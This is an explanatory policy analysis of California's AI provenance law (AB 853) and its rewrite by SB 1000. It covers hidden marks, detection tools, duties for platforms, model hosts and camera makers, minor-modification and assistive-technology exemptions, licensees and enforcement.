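The March 2026 draft of AB 2713 aimed instead to raise the Act's civil penalty from $5,000 to $5,500 per violation, but the amendments of 6 April dropped the increase, according to the bill history from CalMatters (2026). Each day that a platform is in violation counts as a separate violation, as it does for providers. The state Department of Justice had estimated that AB 853 would cost it about $1 million or less and require two more lawyers, an analyst and a legal secretary. That is a small team for supervising the world's largest platforms, though city attorneys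 and county counsels can also sue.

### How platforms treated marked files before the duty

Independent tests suggest that platforms still have much to improve. All eight apps in The Washington Post's test removed the Content Credentials, and the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested labelled only 61% of the marked uploads.

From January 2027, a platform that removes a C2PA record from such a file would probably be violating the law if it could feasibly have kept the record. The platform would also find it hard to argue that it did not know its upload software was removing these records, because the tests were so public.

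The 61% labelling rate is a poor forecast of compliance in 2027. Some of the 39% of files that went unlabelled may have carried only marks outside common standards, which the law would not require platforms to act on. Some of the labels on the other 61% might also fall short of the law's requirements, because a bare "AI" label does not name the system or let anyone inspect the record. The Post's result is clearer but rests on a single video, and neither test covered search engines.

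Even a fully compliant platform cannot display a record that the generator never created. Meta.ai seemed not to have created one for the output that Indicator checked.

### Sites that host AI models

From 1 January 2027, a GenAI hosting platform may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that does not place the hidden mark the Act requires of providers. The rule covers websites and applications from which Californians can download a system's source code or model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It applies to both free and paid downloads, regardless of how many users the platform has. The July 2025 draft had instead covered sites that make a system available for use.

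This rule is the Act's main provision for models that people run on their own computers, but it is hard to apply. A model's weights often add no mark on their own. Separate code may add it, and a user who has downloaded that code can delete it. The Act does not specify whether a host may offer a system whose marking is this easy to remove. Read literally, the ban could even cover text-only models, which place no marks, although the Act does not require their makers to mark anything. A court would probably avoid reading the ban that way.

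The 2025 definitions also did not require a mark for models with fewer than a million users, and it was unclear whether a site could host such a model without one. SB 1000 removes the user threshold, so this question matters much less.

Hosts do not have to test what they offer, since the ban covers only what they do "knowingly". The $5,000 penalty applies to any violator, but the sentence that makes each day a separate violation lists only providers, large platforms and device makers. A host that leaves one unmarked system online for a month could therefore argue that it has committed one violation rather than thirty.

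### One photograph in January 2027

Suppose that on 10 January 2027 someone asks Company A's image generator for a photograph of a flooded street and posts the result on a social network with ten million users. Company A must embed the hidden mark and offer a tool that reads it. It puts the required details into a C2PA record and adds its own watermark as a backup.

The person who posts the picture has no duty under the Act. The network must detect the C2PA record, tell viewers that the record identifies the picture as AI-made, name Company A's system and let them inspect the data. As far as is feasible, it must also not strip the record from the copy it shows or any copy that viewers download.

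If the same person posts a screenshot instead, the C2PA record is gone. The watermark may survive, but the network doesn't have to look for it unless it meets or works with a widely adopted standard, so viewers might see no notice. Someone who suspects the picture came from Company A could still upload it to the company's tool, but AB 853 was supposed to relieve viewers of that burden.

The outcome also changes if the person made the picture at home with a downloaded model. The site hosting the model must not knowingly have offered a system that doesn't mark its output, and the model's developer has its own duties as a provider. But if the user has deleted the marking code, the picture will have no mark for the network to detect. A forum with fewer than two million users would have no duty to check for marks, whether or not the picture had one.

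The next morning, a neighbour photographs a real flood with a new phone. No law yet requires the phone to mark its photos, so the real photo can reach the network unmarked, just like the fake.

### Cameras and other recorders from 2028

The camera rule applies to capture devices that a manufacturer "first produced for sale in the state" on or after 1 January 2028. The term covers anything that can record photographs, audio or video, including phones and voice recorders. A company that only assembles devices is not a manufacturer under the Act.

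Manufacturers must give users the option of a hidden mark containing the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. The device must add the mark by default. The law does not require the mark to include a location, although Becker's office wrote that such marks would help show "when, where, and how" content originated. It also does not require a serial number or the owner's name, which limits the risk that the mark will expose the photographer.

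The duty applies only as far as it is technically feasible and complies with widely adopted specifications. TechNet and CCIA still called marking by default commercially impractical, especially for devices sold to businesses, whose needs differ from consumers'. The July 2025 draft would have required more, including an on-screen indicator whenever the device was applying provenance data.

Assembly staff thought cameras were a better target than AI systems because relatively few companies make cameras and because, they argued, cameras produce far less content than generative AI. The first reason is sound, since copying an open model is much easier than starting to manufacture cameras. The second is doubtful, given how many people carry a phone with a camera, and staff gave no figures to support it.

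A camera's mark gives the owner of a real recording some evidence that it isn't fake, but it proves only that a device recorded something. Someone could point a compliant camera at a screen showing an AI-generated image of a flood and get a photograph with a genuine camera mark.

The benefit will also come slowly. People will keep using phones and cameras made before 2028 for years, so a missing mark will remain weak evidence that a picture is fake. The delay may be longer if "first produced" refers to a product line rather than each unit, because a manufacturer could then keep selling a 2027 model without the marking feature well after the rule begins.

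## August to December 2026: the Act takes effect and is rewritten

The Act's first duties began on 2 August 2026. At a news conference in Sacramento the next day, Becker compared the hidden mark to a "nutrition list" of what went into a piece of media, Piedmont Exedra reported. Becker was already promoting SB 1000, a bill to rewrite those duties, which Newsom signed on 30 September.

### Marks and checking tools at the start

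OpenAI has put C2PA metadata in its images since 2024. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* announced Google's SynthID watermark as a second mark for images, along with a preview of a public tool that checks for both marks. On 31 July, two days before the Act took effect, OpenAI extended the watermark and the tool to audio and let other software query the tool. The Act requires that kind of access, although OpenAI did not mention California in its announcement.

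Other large companies opened public tools at about the same time. The European Broadcasting Union's *EBU Spotlight* (2026) reviewed the tools from Google, Meta and TikTok. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes the metadata that Google and Meta use.

| Company | Marks | Public checking tool | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID watermark, C2PA metadata | In Gemini, Chrome and Search | Missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image |
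| OpenAI | Images: C2PA metadata and SynthID. Audio: SynthID | Web page and programming interface | Does not check video |
| Meta | Content Seal watermark, IPTC metadata | Web page that also accepts links | Missed some of Meta's own images after cropping |
| TikTok | C2PA metadata, invisible watermarks | Preview web page | Accepts images up to 20 MB and videos up to 100 MB |

Platforms may not read metadata even when it follows a common standard. Meta AI labels its images with a tag defined by IPTC, an established standards body. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

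OpenAI's tool also has gaps. OpenAI has discontinued its Sora video app, so few new Sora videos should appear, but the tool cannot check old ones. According to its help page, OpenAI also excludes output that developers get from models it will soon retire, including the video model sora-2. The Act has no exception for such models.

The page also shows how much the law's coverage of text matters. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) reported that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but not released it, partly out of concern for non-native English speakers. In October 2026, OpenAI began watermarking ChatGPT's text in the EU, where the law requires it. It doesn't watermark text for ChatGPT users in California, where the law doesn't require it. The watermark may be of limited use so far. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, it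 caught 69% of marked passages in Spanish, the best of 24 languages, and 42% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark for the weaker languages.

The best count of compliance, from August 2026, is in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. The publication and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies whose traffic exceeded the Act's threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and the audio company ElevenLabs. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detection tool. Of the six that did, only one had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

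The seven missing tools were probably a breach of the law as it stood in August. The missed images are harder to call a breach, because the Act has never set a minimum accuracy. But they show that a "no mark found" result was unreliable even for fresh files from the company that provided the tool.

### What SB 1000 changed

Becker wanted SB 1000 to become law before the Act took effect. The bill had passed the Senate 33 to 1 and had no registered opposition in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but Newsom did not sign it until 30 September. It took effect immediately as Chapter 861 of that year's laws. Companies that had built their systems for August therefore had to review them again, as Morrison Foerster warned in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

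The table compares the 2024 rules with the final text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces.

| | From 2 August 2026 | From 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Any size, if the system is publicly accessible in California |
| Free public tool | "AI detection tool" from the provider | "Disclosure verification tool", which a third party may run |
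| Visible label | Provider must offer it as an option | No duty |
| Content needing the hidden mark | Content "created" by the system; altered content unclear | Created or altered content, except after "minor modification" |
| Details in the mark | Provider, system and version, time and date, unique identifier | Also whether the system created or altered the content |
| Industry standards | Mark "consistent with" them | Mark "compliant or interoperable with" them |
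| Licensee disables marking | Provider revokes the licence within 96 hours | Provider ends the licence or sends a notice within 72 hours |
| Entertainment exemption | Video games, television, streaming, film and interactive experiences | Video games only |
| Assistive technology | Covered | Exempt until 1 January 2029 |

The new name fits because the tool reads marks. Providers can now also limit access to the tool to prevent malicious use, which makes clear that they may shut out someone who uses it to practise removing watermarks.

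Becker argued that the 2024 Act left a gap, because a provider could comply by using a private mark that platforms may ignore under the 2027 rules. The Act already required consistency with industry standards, so the change is smaller than Becker suggested. But "interoperable" is a stricter standard, because it implies that other companies' software can read the mark.

The mark must be extraordinarily difficult to "tamper with" as well as to remove. The 2024 Act required the details in the mark only as far as "technically feasible and reasonable". SB 1000 drops "reasonable", so a provider will find it harder to argue that a feasible mark costs too much.

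The duty to record whether the system created or altered a file could clear up a common confusion by letting the detection tool distinguish a real photograph with one AI edit from a wholly artificial picture. C2PA metadata has room for this record, but a watermark may not. OpenAI warns that a signal alone does not show whether its tools generated or edited a file. For audio, OpenAI lists only a watermark. The Act lets a mark link to a web page with the details, but OpenAI doesn't say whether its audio watermark does.

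### Minor modifications

A provider no longer has to mark a file if its system made only a minor modification. The exemption covers sharpening, resizing, scaling, cropping, removing noise, converting the file format, and changing brightness, contrast, colour or saturation. It sensibly lets someone sharpen a genuine photograph of a flood with an AI tool and get back a file with no AI mark.

But the list names types of edit without limiting their effect. A system that changes a traffic light from red to green in a photograph of a crash has arguably made only "a change to brightness, contrast, or color". A provider could claim that its AI system did only "scaling" when it enlarged a blurred face and invented the missing detail. A court might reject both readings, but the text gives little basis for doing so. CITED, the sponsor of the 2025 amendment, asked for more specific descriptions of the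 editing techniques, according to the Senate privacy committee's April 2026 analysis. The final list is about as general as the one CITED criticised.

### An image generator with 5,000 users

Suppose two people run a website that makes greeting-card pictures with a model they built. It has 5,000 monthly users, some in California. The Act first applied to them on 30 September 2026, with no grace period.

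They must now put a hidden mark in every picture, in a format that follows or works with industry standards. They also need a free public tool that reads the mark, accepts queries from other software and keeps no more personal information than the law requires. If they did nothing during October, they could owe $5,000 a day, or $155,000 for the month.

The third-party option makes this much easier, because the two owners can send users to someone else's tool if it meets the Act's requirements, can read their marks and is easy to find on their site. One shared service could serve thousands of small generators. That answers part of Alan Kyle's 2024 complaint that each start-up would have to build a detector, but such a service has to exist before small providers can rely on it.

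Becker defended the wider coverage by saying that marking costs little compared with developing a model. That is convincing for a company that trains its own large model, but less so for a hobbyist who adapts a free one. Yet the Senate committee's staff cited people who download and modify open-source systems as the reason for removing the threshold. If only popular systems had to add marks, anyone could publish a small, unmarked version of an open model. The change closes that gap, but officials still have to find whoever published the unmarked version. Staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee thought covering more providers might lead to more court cases.

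It is less clear whether the Act covers a website that only passes requests to a large company's model. The Act covers whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system, and a court would have to decide whether running such a website counts. If the model is a current one from OpenAI, the pictures should already carry OpenAI's marks.

### Licensees

Providers no longer have to require licensees by contract to keep the marking function. They only have to tell licensees about their legal obligations when they grant the licence. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice.

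A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must tell the provider which it did. If the licensee doesn't answer, or says it did neither, the provider must report the licensee to the Attorney General. Becker's bill sets no deadline for that report. If the provider uses its full 72 hours and the licensee its full 96, an unmarked system can keep running for seven days after the provider discovers the problem, compared with four days under the old rule.

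In exchange, licensees appear to lose their exemption from the $5,000 penalty, which now applies to any "violator". Providers still do not have to monitor their licensees, and the word "identifiable" means they do not have to trace anonymous people who download an open model.

### The dispute over visible labels

Becker, who had written the visible label into the 2024 Act, now argued for removing it. In a statement to both committees, Becker said such labels imply that labelled content is suspect and unlabelled content authentic, "regardless of whether either inference is warranted". The Senate committee's staff added that visible labels are easy to fake.

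ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, told the Senate committee that offenders reportedly label real images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated, hoping that investigators will look at other files first. A false label could delay a child's rescue. However, the offenders in this account add the labels themselves, so ending a provider's duty to offer users a label would not stop them.

CITED opposed the deletion. It called visible labels "the most accessible way a consumer can quickly discern the origins of digital content" and argued that in the vast majority of cases their usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading people. It also pointed to Washington State, whose legislature had just passed HB 1170, a similar law that includes the visible label. A provider that serves both states may therefore have to keep offering the label.

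Becker is right that a missing label proves little, but so does a missing hidden mark. From January 2027, large platforms will have to turn hidden marks into information that viewers can see, and people may draw the same false conclusion when a post lacks that information. CITED is right that a visible label is easier to use than a checking tool, but its case is weaker for this duty because the label was always optional.

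The deletion most affects honest users who want their label to stay visible in an email, in print or on a small forum, where the platform rules do not apply, though they can still add one. TechNet called visible labelling "unfeasible", but an earlier version of OpenAI's help page told users they could get a visible watermark by asking for it in their prompt. The later version omits that advice.

### Assistive technology and the industry's requests

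Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, asked for an exemption for audio-based assistive technology, an issue the 2024 debate had missed. Some people with ALS, cerebral palsy and other conditions speak through AI-generated voices. The group argued that marking this audio as AI-generated would misdescribe human speech, because the words are the speaker's own, and could reveal a disability.

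Becker feared that bad actors would abuse an exemption, so the June version instead required the hidden mark to record whether the system was designed mainly as assistive technology. That would have made the privacy problem worse, because the mark would have suggested that the speaker was disabled.

The final text exempts systems "designed to primarily function as assistive technology" from the Act until 1 January 2029. After that, these systems must add marks that identify the systems as assistive. The exemption depends on the system's design, not on who uses it, so it doesn't help someone who speaks through an ordinary commercial voice generator.

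A provider that falsely describes its system as assistive can face a penalty of $50,000 for each day. That penalty expires on 1 January 2029, the day the assistive label first has to appear in files. The ordinary penalty clause expressly excludes false assistive claims, so from then on officials would probably have to argue that the false statement made the hidden mark itself defective, which carries the usual $5,000 penalty.

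TechNet supported the bill in June but asked for three changes. The final text grants one of them in part:

- TechNet wanted an exemption for systems supplied to businesses, because a provider cannot control what its customers generate. The final text has no such exemption.
- It wanted providers to be able to use limited operational data to maintain and improve their tools. The final text still restricts personal information to what is "strictly necessary" to comply.
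- It wanted licensees to answer for their own compliance. The final text gives them a direct duty to fix the system or stop using it, but the provider must still send the notice and report those that fail to comply.

The entertainment exemption also changed after June. Becker had by then agreed to leave its scope alone, but the final text removes television, streaming, film and interactive experiences from it. This may have little practical effect. A film studio that uses a private AI system already has no duty as a provider, because the public cannot access the system.

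### Enforcement and earlier lawsuits

SB 1000 does not change who can enforce the Act, but it requires the Attorney General to set up a way for providers to report licensees. These reports will give the state some information about unmarked systems that it would otherwise have to find itself.

The Assembly committee noted in June that legal challenges have blocked two other California laws on deepfakes. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain election content, and AB 2839 banned the distribution of some deceptively altered election material. The Act differs from both because it requires companies to mark files and carry the marks, without restricting what people may post. A ruling against either law would not automatically apply to the Act.

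Supporters present the Act as a substitute for federal rules. At Becker's news conference, David Evan Harris of CITED accused Washington of "abdicating responsibility". The rewrite came at a tense time between California and the federal government. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) says late September illustrated "the growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance". When announcing the new laws, the California governor's office mocked the White House over the term "super intelligence".

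SB 1000 also stops lawsuits that officials filed before 30 September if the conduct no longer violates the Act. Suppose a city attorney had sued one provider on 1 September for not offering a visible label and another for having no detection tool. The label case would have to end, because the label is no longer compulsory. The detection tool case could continue, unless the provider had been sending users to a third-party tool that meets the new requirements. The clause does not mention cases filed after 30 September, so it leaves open whether an official could still sue in December over a visible label that was missing in August.
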